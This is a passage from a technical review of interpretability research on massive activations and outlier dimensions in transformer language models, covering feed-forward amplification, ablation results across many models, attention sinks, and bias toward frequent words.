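*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also traces the values to one early layer in each model examined. This pattern is common, but in Phi-2 and OPT the values build up over many layers, and Owen and colleagues found that they keep rising with depth in Gemma-2-2B and some Gemma 3 models. This may be because these Gemma models normalise after each step as well as before it.

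### The feed-forward step as an amplifier

In LLaMA and Qwen models, the nonlinear function in the feed-forward step is $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x/(1+e^{-x})$. It is close to $x$ when $x$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $x$ is large and negative. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in the step-up block of LLaMA-2-7B, SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged for the tokens that are about to develop massive activations. Replacing $\mathrm{SiLU}(x)$ with $x$ gives the output at coordinate $k$ as

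$$F(h)_k \approx \sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\,(w^{\text{gate}}_i \cdot h)(w^{\text{up}}_i \cdot h) = h^\top U_k h, \qquad U_k = \sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\, w^{\text{gate}}_i (w^{\text{up}}_i)^\top,$$

where $h$ is the token's normalised vector and $w^{\text{gate}}_i$ and $w^{\text{up}}_i$ are the $i$-th rows of the two input matrices. Each term multiplies two projections of $h$, so the output is quadratic in $h$.

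Only the symmetric part of $U_k$, which is $S_k = \tfrac12(U_k + U_k^\top)$, affects the result. A symmetric matrix splits into perpendicular directions $s_j$ of length one, each with a strength $\lambda_j$:

$$h^\top S_k h = \sum_j \lambda_j (s_j \cdot h)^2.$$

At most coordinates, no single strength stands out. At the coordinates that develop massive activations, one strength $\lambda_\star$ is orders of magnitude larger than the others. Normalisation gives $h$ a length of $\sqrt d$, if the weight matrices absorb the learned gain. With $\theta$ as the angle between $h$ and the dominant direction $s_\star$, the output is therefore

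$$F(h)_k \approx \lambda_\star (s_\star \cdot h)^2 = \lambda_\star\, d \cos^2\theta.$$

In the preprint, the last expression has $\sqrt d$ and an unsquared cosine, but this does not follow from the squared projection in the previous line.

In LLaMA-2-7B, $d$ is 4,096. For a vector in a random direction, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$, so the output is about $\lambda_\star$. For a vector at 45 degrees to $s_\star$, $\cos^2\theta$ is 0.5 and the output is 2,048 times $\lambda_\star$. The same weights can therefore have a very large effect on a few tokens even if they barely affect the rest.

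The affected coordinates share nearly the same $s_\star$, which explains why they spike together and in fixed proportions. If one alignment drives them, they should vary by the same percentage, and earlier measurements by Sun and colleagues fit this prediction. Across 100 texts, the two largest values in LLaMA-2-7B averaged 2,557 and −1,507, each with a standard deviation of 5.5% of its mean. The exceptional $U_k$ matrices come from a few unusually large output weights, discussed in the section on high-gain rows.

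### A single gating channel

SiLU changes its input in most models. Mao, Chen and colleagues compared SiLU's input and output on the first token in six models (*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, 2026). In LLaMA-2-7B, the input and output had a cosine similarity of 0.97, and the output was 0.81 times as long as the input. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the figures were 0.23 and 0.16, so SiLU removed most of the input.

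The output can still grow quadratically. Suppose that one coordinate $i$ of the normalised input has the value $x$ and the others stay fixed. As $x$ grows, SiLU passes on the hidden units whose gate weight for that coordinate is positive and shuts off those whose gate weight is negative. The output approaches

$$F(h) \approx x^2 \sum_{j:\, W_{\text{gate}}^{(j,i)} > 0} W_{\text{gate}}^{(j,i)}\, W_{\text{up}}^{(j,i)}\, W_{\text{down}}^{(:,j)},$$

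where $W_{\text{down}}^{(:,j)}$ is the $j$-th column of the output matrix.

For most choices of $i$, this sum mixes many columns. But in each of the six models, Mao and colleagues found one coordinate, which they call the massive activation gating channel, for which one to three columns dominate the sum. These columns already have the shape of a massive activation, with most of their weight in a few entries. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the gating channel is channel 894, counting from zero. For one random string of five tokens, its value was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the others.

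The channel's position and the sign of its value differ between models. It is channel 310 in LLaMA-2-7B and channel 4,626 in QwQ-32B. A large positive value produces massive activations in the LLaMA models, while a large negative value does so in the Qwen models and Ministral-3-3B.

A large value in this channel is enough to trigger the amplifier. When Mao and colleagues fed random vectors to the feed-forward step of LLaMA-3.2-1B, massive activations appeared if channel 894 held the largest entry, but not if channel 0 or 1,742 did. It is less clear that the channel controls the effect on real text. They overwrote the channel's value at the first token of ten ordinary sentences and measured the next layer's attention to that token. The attention averaged 0.89 in the unaltered model and stayed there for every setting down to −2.5, then fell to about 0.46 at −7.5 and below. Setting the channel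 to zero therefore left the sink intact. Other tokens also have values near zero in this channel but do not spike, so other coordinates must also help trigger the effect at the first token.

The gating channel may be a special case of the direction $s_\star$, since a single channel is a direction along one coordinate. Normalisation could also help create the large value. Shi and colleagues found that in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the learned gains before the feed-forward step enlarge the first token's vector much more than other tokens', mainly at the coordinates with the largest gains.

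### Which tokens trigger it

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested how much the first token's identity matters by placing every token in each model's vocabulary at position zero. Massive activations appeared for 99.65% of the 32,000 tokens in LLaMA-2-7B, 98.4% in Qwen2.5-7B and 99.9% in Qwen3-8B. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose embeddings had barely changed from their initial values. At later positions, the same vocabulary tokens rarely triggered massive activations.

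They explain this by noting that the first token attends only to itself. The attention step therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, and this map turns its vector towards $s_\star$. The map cannot be the whole explanation, because the value vectors of later tokens pass through the same weights, so the unmixed attention output that Kiya and colleagues identified must matter too. Full stops and line breaks can have nearly unmixed output as well, by attending mostly to themselves in the early layers.

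In some model families, a token does not get massive activations just by being first. Owen and colleagues found none in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B when the input had no BOS token. Mistral-7B still has some without BOS, and zeroing them raises its perplexity from 5.00 to 1.8 million. Since Mistral loses nearly all of its attention sink at position zero without BOS, the remaining massive activations are probably on punctuation and minor words. Its heads may attend to those tokens instead, which would help explain why the model still predicts text so well without its usual sink.

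### How normalisation produces a nearly constant vector

Besides shrinking a token's ordinary entries, normalisation caps every entry at $\sqrt d$ before the gain is applied and makes the tokens with massive activations nearly identical. The four massive activations in LLaMA-2-7B, ignoring signs, are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The ratio of the first two is 1.69 and that of the last two is 1.68, which suggests that one pair belongs to the starting token and the other to a full stop or line break. Dividing each pair by its own root mean square over 4,096 coordinates gives roughly 55 and 33.

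Normalisation therefore removes the threefold difference in size between the two tokens. Both now have almost the same vector, with two large entries and thousands of tiny ones. In LLaMA-2-7B, the cosine similarity between the vectors of such tokens approaches 1 after the step-up block, although the vectors differed before it.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* that the model uses this constant vector, and that the extreme numbers are only an intermediate step in computing it. In their account, the key matrix amplifies the vector, the query matrix turns other tokens towards it, and the value matrix shrinks it almost to zero. They applied this idea to storing models at lower numerical precision, which large values make difficult. Their method clamps the spikes and inserts precomputed vectors in their place, and it performs about as well as the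 best comparable methods.

### Removing the values from seventeen models

In the original experiments, Sun and colleagues zeroed four massive activations in LLaMA-2-7B, and the model's average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing four median-sized activations did no harm. They concluded that massive activations were indispensable, but they had tested only two LLaMA models.

Owen and colleagues repeated the test on many more models. They changed the values in the layer where massive activations first appear, then let the rest of the network run as usual. The table shows perplexity on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, with a BOS token at the start. The rows go from the smallest relative change to the largest.

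| Model | Unaltered | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 64.40 | 64.30 | 64.40 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 | 9.79 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
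| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172.25 | 6.90 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| OLMo-7B-0724 | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |

Zeroing the massive activations changed perplexity by 11% or less in eight of the seventeen models that had them. It multiplied perplexity by between 10 and 25 in three models, and by more than 600 in the other six. An eighteenth model, OLMo-2-7B, had no massive activations. Guessing uniformly at random among LLaMA-2-7B's 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 32,000. Mistral-7B has a vocabulary of similar size, so its perplexity of 26 million after zeroing means it gives the correct tokens far less probability than random guessing would.

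The order of magnitude matters more than the exact figures. Sun and colleagues recorded an infinite perplexity for LLaMA-2-7B without a BOS token, where Owen and colleagues measured 8,115, but the model is useless in either case. Small changes also depend on the test text. Zeroing raises the perplexity of Gemma-3-1B by 4% on WikiText but by 27% on PG-19, a collection of books. The Phi-2 row is weaker evidence than the others because the unaltered model's perplexity is twice that of the much smaller GPT-2, which suggests the test did not suit Phi-2.

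Setting the values to their means is nearly harmless in all seventeen models. Activations on the BOS token never vary, so the runs without BOS are a better test. In those runs, LLaMA-2-7B stayed at 5.12 and Mistral-7B went from 5.00 to 4.98, but Gemma-3-4B rose from 8.47 to 9.00. In most models, then, the values hardly need to vary with the text.

### The search for a predictor

A model's size does not predict whether it depends on its massive activations. Removing them is disastrous for Gemma-3-4B but not for the smaller or larger Gemma 3 model. The size of the activations does not predict this either, since values in the Gemma 3 models exceed 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit number format, while those in LLaMA-2-7B are in the low thousands.

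Whether a model has a gated feed-forward step only roughly predicts whether it tolerates having its massive activations zeroed. Most models without a gated step tolerate it, but Falcon-7B does not. Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4 have gated steps and also tolerate it.

Owen and colleagues found one weak link between how a model's largest activations change with depth and how much removing them harms its performance. The harm tends to be greater if the values rise quickly in the first few layers, stay flat and then fall quickly, as in LLaMA-2-7B. In Falcon-7B the steps are slightly more gradual and the harm is moderate. In Falcon-2-11B the values rise in several steps through the middle layers, and removing them does little. Gemma-7B is an exception, because its values spike in the last layer but removing them causes the worst collapse of all.

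The method may explain part of this pattern, because zeroing the values where they first appear removes them completely only if no later layer writes them again. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Pythia 410M and Qwen2-7B, which build their massive activations in several stages, blocking one stage only partly removed the effects under study. Falcon-2-11B could therefore seem to work without its massive activations because its later layers rebuild them. Zeroing the values after every layer that writes them would show whether this happens. Incomplete removal is a less likely explanation for Gemma-3-12B, because Gemma-3-4B's values also rise with depth and were zeroed in the same way, yet its perplexity rose 25-fold.

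### Massive activations as a fixed bias

Sun and colleagues argue that massive activations serve as a bias, a constant that does not depend on the input. They argue this because the activations vary little between texts and the model works normally when they are replaced with their means. The first token is an obvious place to store such a constant, since every text has a first token.

The constant could affect attention in two ways. If $C$ is the set of tokens with massive activations, a head's output at token $t$ splits into

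$$o_t = \sum_{i \in C} a_{ti} v_i + \sum_{i \notin C} a_{ti} v_i.$$

Sun and colleagues found that the first sum is nearly identical for all tokens $t$, so the head adds roughly the same vector everywhere. According to Chen, Lee and colleagues, however, the value vectors in this sum are close to zero. The constant would then matter mainly through its key, which draws attention away from other tokens. The mean replacement results fit both the first account, a broadcast sink, and the second, a no-op sink.

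Some of the dependence on this constant appears to be reversible. Shi and colleagues blanked out the first token's entire input to attention in Qwen3-4B, starting at the layer where massive activations emerge. The model's average score on five tests fell from 64.4 to 37.9, but reached 62.2 when they fine-tuned the model with the blanking in place. In training experiments that supplied an explicit bias, massive activations disappeared from GPT-2 but not from a LLaMA model with one billion parameters.

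### Compression of the middle layers

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues link massive activations to a model's internal vectors becoming less varied in its middle layers. They stack the vectors of all $T$ tokens into a matrix $X$ and compute its singular values $\sigma_j$, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If one direction accounts for nearly all of the total, the matrix has low entropy and they call it compressed.

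A single long vector is enough to cause this. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector $x_0$, let $R$ be the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths, and let $\theta_i$ be the angle between $x_i$ and $x_0$. The largest squared singular value is at least the total that lies along $x_0$:

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge \left\| X \frac{x_0}{\|x_0\|} \right\|^2 = M + \sum_{i \ne 0} \|x_i\|^2 \cos^2\theta_i = M + \alpha R,$$

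where $\alpha$ is the average of $\cos^2\theta_i$, weighted by squared length. The squared singular values add up to $M + R$, so the top direction's share is at least $(M+\alpha R)/(M+R)$. If the first token's vector is 1,000 times as long as those of 99 other tokens, this share is at least 99.99%, even if $\alpha$ is zero.

A matrix with one enormous row counts as compressed even if all its other rows point in different directions, so low entropy does not show that the other tokens have lost information. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues go beyond the theorem when they suggest that models mix information between tokens in roughly the first fifth of their layers, compress it until about 85% of the way through, and then refine it for the next prediction.

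Researchers removed what the first feed-forward step adds to the BOS token in LLaMA3 8B to test how massive activations relate to compression and attention sinks. This prevented compression, with entropy staying at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the sink rate fell from at least 85% to zero. In Pythia 410M, removing the feed-forward contributions also prevented compression, but the attention sinks remained. Massive activations therefore appear necessary for attention sinks in LLaMA3 8B but not in Pythia 410M.

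*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) proposes a related division of roles, in which sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens and massive activations limit mixing between those tokens and the sink. In its experiments, sinks disappeared when massive activations were suppressed but returned when the sink token's value vector was also removed.

### Robustness to small changes in the input

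In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) propose that massive activations make a network's predictions more stable. Their theory concerns networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on. Each unit has a boundary where it switches on or off, and between boundaries the whole network is a linear function. The distance from an input $x$ to the boundary of a unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$ is

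$$\frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|}.$$

If one coordinate of $x$ is far larger than the others, and the unit's weight on it is large enough, this distance grows with that coordinate, so a small change to the input is less likely to switch any units.

They tested this by zeroing the largest activations and attacking the models with small input changes designed to alter their predictions. The last two columns give the share of predictions, correct or not, that the attack left unchanged.

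| Model | Values zeroed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Unchanged before | Unchanged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny (images) | 4 | 71.9% | 59.4% | 39.8% | 21.9% |
| Small GPT (Shakespeare) | 4 | 63.5% | 26.0% | 59.4% | 2.0% |
| Pythia 160M | 6 | 41.2% | 21.1% | 6.6% | 1.0% |

Zeroing the same number of random values changed accuracy by less than one percentage point and stability by at most about two. The large values clearly matter in these models, but zeroing them also damages ordinary predictions, and that damage alone may make the models unstable. Fahradyan and colleagues acknowledge that the theory leaves out attention and normalisation. This omission is serious for language models, because normalisation stops a large coordinate from growing without limit before it reaches the next step.

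The extreme values that Fahradyan and colleagues study in language models may also be a different structure from the massive activations in LLaMA-2-7B. In the small GPT and the Pythia models, every token has them, which makes them look more like outlier dimensions. Fahradyan and colleagues note this difference and leave open whether their account applies to LLaMA-2.

### Gradient regulation during training

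Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the function in training instead. Training adjusts a network using gradients, which measure how a small change in each number would change the loss, and computes them from the last layer back to the first. If $\delta_t$ is the gradient at a head's output for token $t$, the gradient that reaches the value vector of token $s$ is

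$$\nabla_{v_s} = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, \delta_t.$$

Gradients flow back to a token through the same attention weights that carry information from it. If 1,000 later tokens each give the first token half their attention, and their gradients share a common part $\mu$, that part adds $500\mu$ to the gradient of the first token's value vector. In models that included Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times as large as the average over the next 31 tokens.

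Massive activations can reduce this pressure, because the limit on the gradient that passes back through RMSNorm falls as its input $x$ grows:

$$\|\nabla_x\| \le \frac{\max_i |g_i|}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\, \|\nabla_y\|,$$

where $y$ is the normalised vector and $g$ is the learned gain. Making $x$ ten times larger reduces this limit tenfold but hardly changes $y$. When Chen, Lin and Yao trained models with a modification that weakens gradients on the value path, massive activations shrank while the sinks remained. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that gated attention reduces both gradient concentration and massive activations in Pythia-410M. The gate also weakens the sink there, so this result cannot isolate the effect of the gradients.

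The formula depends on the size of the whole vector, not on any one coordinate. McClendon and colleagues confirmed this in a model with 51 million parameters. The gradient multiplied by the root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95 whichever large coordinate they removed. Removing the largest one changed the root mean square by about 5%. That model has many large coordinates of similar size, so the result may not carry over to models in which a few coordinates are much larger than the rest.

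The bound also doesn't explain why the values stop growing. McClendon and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a standard part of training that steadily shrinks all weights. The peak size was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is now the strength of the decay, so quartering the decay roughly doubles the peak. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the largest activation was 3,818 with weight decay and 12,275 without it.

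Gradient regulation most easily explains, of these accounts, why removing massive activations barely affects some models. A model computes no gradients when it generates text, so activations that stabilized its training could become redundant. In other models, later layers could have come to depend on the constant vector that these activations produce. This is a conjecture, but it would gain support if GPT-2 and OPT-6.7B, which predict text equally well without their massive activations, trained less stably when prevented from forming them.

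## Outlier dimensions and the prediction of frequent words

Outlier dimensions take extreme values for most inputs. They are more numerous than massive activations and are most common in the last layer, where the model converts its final vector into a prediction. Zeroing them made five of eight recent language models predict common words less often, but removing them from BERT, an older model, made it predict common words more often.

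### Measuring outlier dimensions

Macocco and colleagues gave each model the first 100 words of each of 50,000 Wikipedia passages and checked whether it correctly predicted the next token. They define an outlier dimension as one whose median value is in the top 1%, so its value is that extreme for at least half of the passages. Since only 1% of values are that extreme, at most 2% of dimensions can qualify, or about 102 in a model with 5,120, and all eight models have far fewer than 2%.

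The threshold is relative, so a dimension could qualify without being very large, but the outlier dimensions in these models average 9 to 29 standard deviations above the mean size. Most are not outliers in earlier layers, which suggests that they are related to the model's output.

### Zeroing them in eight models

Macocco and colleagues set the outlier dimensions of the last layer to zero and repeated the test. They also counted how many different tokens each model predicted over the 50,000 passages.

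| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, zeroed | Distinct tokens, intact | Distinct tokens, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-12b | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| mistral-7b | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| llama-8b | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| olmo2-13b | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| qwen-14b | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
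| opt-13b | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| gemma-9b | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| stable-12b | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

In the first five models, zeroing the outlier dimensions lowered accuracy by 5 to 18 percentage points and increased the variety of predicted tokens by 12% to 60%. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. Macocco and colleagues conclude that the outlier dimensions favor common words, so the models predict rarer words more often without them.

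The reverse experiment supports this. When everything except the outlier dimensions was zeroed, pythia-12b predicted only 195 different tokens, and it predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. Its accuracy was 4.7%, compared with less than 0.1% when 36 random coordinates were kept instead. Always guessing common words is enough to explain this score, since "the" and "a" are the correct answer for 7.5% of the passages.

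They also compared how often a model predicts each token with how often the token occurs in Wikipedia text. On logarithmic scales, a slope of 1 means predictions rise in proportion to frequency, and a steeper slope means the model overuses common words. Zeroing the outlier dimensions lowered the slope from 1.35 to 0.74 in pythia-12b and from 1.24 to 0.64 in olmo2-13b. The intact models' slopes above 1 are unsurprising, because a model that always outputs its most likely token will choose "the" whenever no single rarer word is more probable, even if its probabilities are accurate.

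### How the last layer favors common words

The last step of a language model multiplies its final vector $c$ by the unembedding matrix, which has one row $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. The result is a score for each token, called a logit, and the token with the highest logit is the most probable. If $O$ is the set of outlier dimensions, the logit splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{logit}_t = c \cdot u_t = \sum_{i \in O} c_i u_{ti} + \sum_{i \notin O} c_i u_{ti}.$$

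Suppose a model has one outlier dimension, with a value of 20 in every context. In that dimension, the unembedding matrix has an entry of 0.25 for "the" and 0.05 for each of the rarer words "States" and "Paris". The dimension therefore always adds 5 to the logit of "the" and 1 to the logit of each rarer word. The values of the other dimensions depend on the context.

| Context | Candidate | Outlier dimension | Other coordinates | Logit |
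|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the United" | the | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| "the United" | States | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| "She moved to" | the | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| "She moved to" | Paris | 1 | 6 | 7 |

The intact model predicts "States" in the first context and "the" in the second. Zeroing the outlier dimension leaves the first prediction unchanged but changes the second to "Paris", because "Paris" then has a score of 6 and "the" has a score of 4.

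In pythia-12b, for example, the 36 outlier dimensions add about 5 to the logit of "the" and much less to that of "States", even in contexts where the model predicts "States". The other 5,084 coordinates favor "States" strongly enough to outweigh them. Only differences between logits affect the prediction, because the softmax cancels anything added equally to every logit. The outlier dimensions in olmo2-13b also favor common words, by lowering their logits less than those of rarer words.

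Macocco and colleagues compare the outlier dimensions to a constant term. If the comparison is right, replacing each dimension with its average value should do much less harm than zeroing it, as happens with massive activations. They did not run this test, which would be informative because the values of some outlier dimensions vary with the frequency of the word the model predicts.

The large values seem to come from fixed weights. In pythia-12b, they coincide far more often than expected by chance with extreme entries in the last feed-forward output matrix and in the gain and bias of the final normalisation. In llama-8b and opt-13b, the source appears to be only the feed-forward matrix, and in stable-12b, mainly the normalisation gain.

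After 500 training steps, pythia-12b already overused common words such as "the", "that" and "and", although it had only one outlier dimension. It had 38 outlier dimensions by step 4,000, but zeroing them reduced accuracy by only 0.4 points, compared with 3.3 points at step 16,000 and 8.7 at the end of training. Only 11 of those 38 were still outlier dimensions in the finished model. Training therefore seems to have gradually moved an existing tendency into these dimensions.

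### Three models that do not fit

In opt-13b, the outlier dimensions are large, but their contributions to a logit add up to almost nothing. For example, two dimensions with values of 30 and −30 would add 6 and −6 to a token's logit if the token's unembedding entry were 0.2 in both. Zeroing both would leave the logit unchanged, while zeroing only one would change it by 6. The contributions also sum to nearly zero in gemma-9b. Macocco and colleagues measured this for only a few tokens in each model, and the only common word they used for opt-13b was "I". Opt-13b predicts 14% more distinct tokens after its outlier dimensions are zeroed, a larger relative increase than in mistral-7b, so they may still slightly favor some common words.

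Macocco and colleagues suggest that these dimensions may function more like massive activations, which influence attention. They cannot do so in the last layer, because no attention step follows it, but they could be left over from earlier layers, where they might have affected attention. This would fit with the fact that opt-13b and gemma-9b also differ from all the other models in not having many more outlier dimensions in the last layer than in the layers before it.

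Stable-12b differs in another way. It depends heavily on its outlier dimensions, losing 19 points of accuracy when they are zeroed, but zeroing them also makes it favor common words more. It predicts fewer than a quarter as many distinct tokens, and its frequency slope rises from 1.27 to 1.72. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the outlier dimensions, the median probability of the correct token was about $e^{-27.8}$, far lower than a random guess would give it. One possible explanation is that these dimensions add a lot to the logits of wrong tokens, and the other coordinates normally offset this. Zeroing the outlier dimensions would then leave that offset unbalanced.

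### Word frequency outside the outlier dimensions

A model can favor common words without using outlier dimensions to do so. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) studies the bias vector that the final normalisation adds in BERT and GPT-2. Removing this vector made both models predict common words less often. The paper measures the effect as the divergence between a model's average predictions and the word frequencies in its training text, which is zero when the two match. The divergence rose from 0.14 to 0.83 in the smallest GPT-2 and from 0.20 to 0.39 in BERT-base, but only from 0.14 to 0.17 in the largest GPT-2.

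Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, looked for word frequency in the unembedding matrix $W$ itself. They fitted a single vector $d$ so that $\mathrm{softmax}(Wd)$ came as close as possible to the word frequencies in a large body of text. Any final vector then splits into a multiple of $d$ and a remainder at right angles to it, $y = \lambda d + y_\perp$. The model's probability for word $w$ becomes

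$$p(w \mid \text{context}) \propto p_{\text{freq}}(w)^{\lambda} \cdot \exp\big[(W y_\perp)_w\big],$$

where $p_{\text{freq}}(w)$ is approximately the word's frequency. If $\lambda$ is 1, word frequency has its full effect, and if $\lambda$ is 0, it has none.

In a Wikipedia passage, $\lambda$ starts high and falls as the model gets more context. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the passages' tokens, $\lambda$ stayed high, so the fall depends on useful context and not just on length. Reducing $\lambda$ in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved its score on school math problems, while increasing it lowered the score.

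This result seems to conflict with the finding that outlier dimensions act like a constant. Both could be true if the outlier dimensions provide a fixed preference for common words and other coordinates adjust it to the context. Liu and colleagues found their direction in all four model families they examined (Llama, Qwen, Pythia and Gemma). The Gemma models were from a later generation than gemma-9b, but the result suggests that more models encode word frequency than use outlier dimensions to do so.

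It may also matter that opt-13b and gemma-9b use the same matrix to convert tokens into vectors and to compute logits, while the other six models use separate matrices. A shared matrix has to serve both purposes, which might make it harder to reserve a few coordinates for word frequency. But GPT-2 also shares its matrix and is still biased toward common words, so sharing does not rule out some kind of frequency mechanism.

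### The opposite result in BERT

BERT predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. It normalises after each step, so the gain and bias of the last normalisation in a layer directly control the size of each coordinate leaving that layer. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) searched for coordinates whose gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers.

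BERT-base has two outlier dimensions, 308 and 381. Removing both by setting 48 of the model's 110 million parameters to zero raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Removing two random dimensions raised it only to 2.31. In RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, removing two outlier dimensions raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85. GPT-2 was less sensitive. Removing one dimension raised its loss from 3.0 to 3.2, although removing six multiplied its perplexity by more than 300.

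In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) then examined which words BERT predicts without these two dimensions. They hid 15% of the tokens in 200,000 Wikipedia sentences and had the model fill them in. When they removed dimensions 308 and 381 from every layer, BERT predicted common words more often and rare words less often, and RoBERTa behaved similarly.

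They also found that the values of the two dimensions correlate with the frequency of the token BERT is reading. The relationship in pythia-12b instead concerns the frequency of the token the model is about to predict.

To test whether word frequency causes outlier dimensions, Puccetti and colleagues trained smaller BERT models on altered text. When they replaced many common tokens with rare ones, removing the worst outlier dimension lowered accuracy on a language test by only 2.4 points, compared with 13 to 32 points in models trained on text with its usual word frequencies. However, the altered text also made the intact model about 3 points worse, and the researchers acknowledge that this could explain part of the difference.

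### Why the direction might differ

Macocco and colleagues suggest two reasons for the discrepancy. Their models, unlike BERT, predict the next token from earlier text only, and the two groups used different criteria to identify outlier dimensions. Puccetti and colleagues count a dimension only if removing it is at least five times as damaging on their language test, so dimensions that are harmless to remove, like those in opt-13b, could never qualify. The criterion can also determine whether a model has any outlier dimensions. Puccetti and colleagues found none in the speech model Wav2Vec, while *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) reports unusually large dimensions in wav2vec2, judging by size alone.

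Neither reason is a complete explanation. Removing the final normalisation bias had the same effect in BERT and GPT-2, so BERT's architecture doesn't automatically reverse the effect of removing a frequency signal. Stable-12b is stronger evidence against both. Like the other seven models, it predicts the next token, and Macocco and colleagues used the same criterion for it, but its predictions shifted toward common words, as BERT's did.

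The researchers also removed the dimensions in different places. Macocco and colleagues zeroed them in the last layer, after the model had finished processing the context. Puccetti and colleagues removed them from every layer of BERT. In their example, this eliminated the strong attention that many heads give to punctuation and to the special tokens that mark the start and end of the text, so the model may have lost much of its ability to use context.

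Models that cannot use context tend to fall back on common words, as the shuffled passages showed. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that a model's predictions are closer to overall word frequencies when it is less confident. BERT's shift toward common words could therefore result from general damage, and would then not be evidence that its outlier dimensions normally suppress those words. Kovaleva and colleagues found that removing the dimensions from BERT's last layer alone did little harm, which fits this explanation.

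Researchers could check this by removing the outlier dimensions from only the last layer of BERT and from every layer of pythia-12b, then recording which words each model predicts. If where the dimensions are removed is the cause, removing them from every layer should shift pythia-12b's predictions toward common words. Stable-12b would still need a separate explanation, because its predictions shifted toward common words when only the last layer was changed.

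### Replacing channels in LLaMA-3.2-3B

Researchers have also studied the weights that create large coordinates throughout a model. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, call a coordinate an outlier channel if its average is far above the overall average and its values vary little. In the models they examined, outlier channels first appear after the first layer's normalisation, mostly because the learned gain enlarges some coordinates more than others.

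They then replaced unusual channels in the weights of LLaMA-3.2-3B with the mean, and did the same to an equal number of random channels. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text, which was 7.83 for the unaltered model. A lower cutoff, in standard deviations (SD), means they replaced more channels.

| Weights changed | Channels replaced | Beyond 6 SD | Beyond 4 SD | Beyond 2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
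| Normalisation gains | Outliers | 8.35 | 11.42 | 61.95 |
| Normalisation gains | Random | 7.83 | 7.91 | 8.04 |
| Query, key and value weights | Outliers | 7.84 | 7.92 | 10.97 |
| Query, key and value weights | Random | 7.83 | 7.84 | 14.04 |
| Feed-forward weights | Outliers | 7.83 | 7.91 | 15.38 |
| Feed-forward weights | Random | 7.83 | 7.85 | 9.50 |

The model depends most on the unusual normalisation gains. At the lowest cutoff, replacing outliers in the query, key and value weights does less harm than replacing random channels, so extreme weights are not always important.

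Raman and colleagues did not report which words the altered model predicted, so the experiment cannot show whether the channels favor common words. Replacing the normalisation gains also changes the input to every attention and feed-forward step, not just the final prediction. The perplexities cannot be compared directly with the accuracy losses from zeroing last-layer coordinates.

### Distorted measures of similarity

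Outlier dimensions can also mislead researchers who study a model without altering it. A standard way to compare two internal vectors is cosine similarity, which is a sum with one term for each coordinate:

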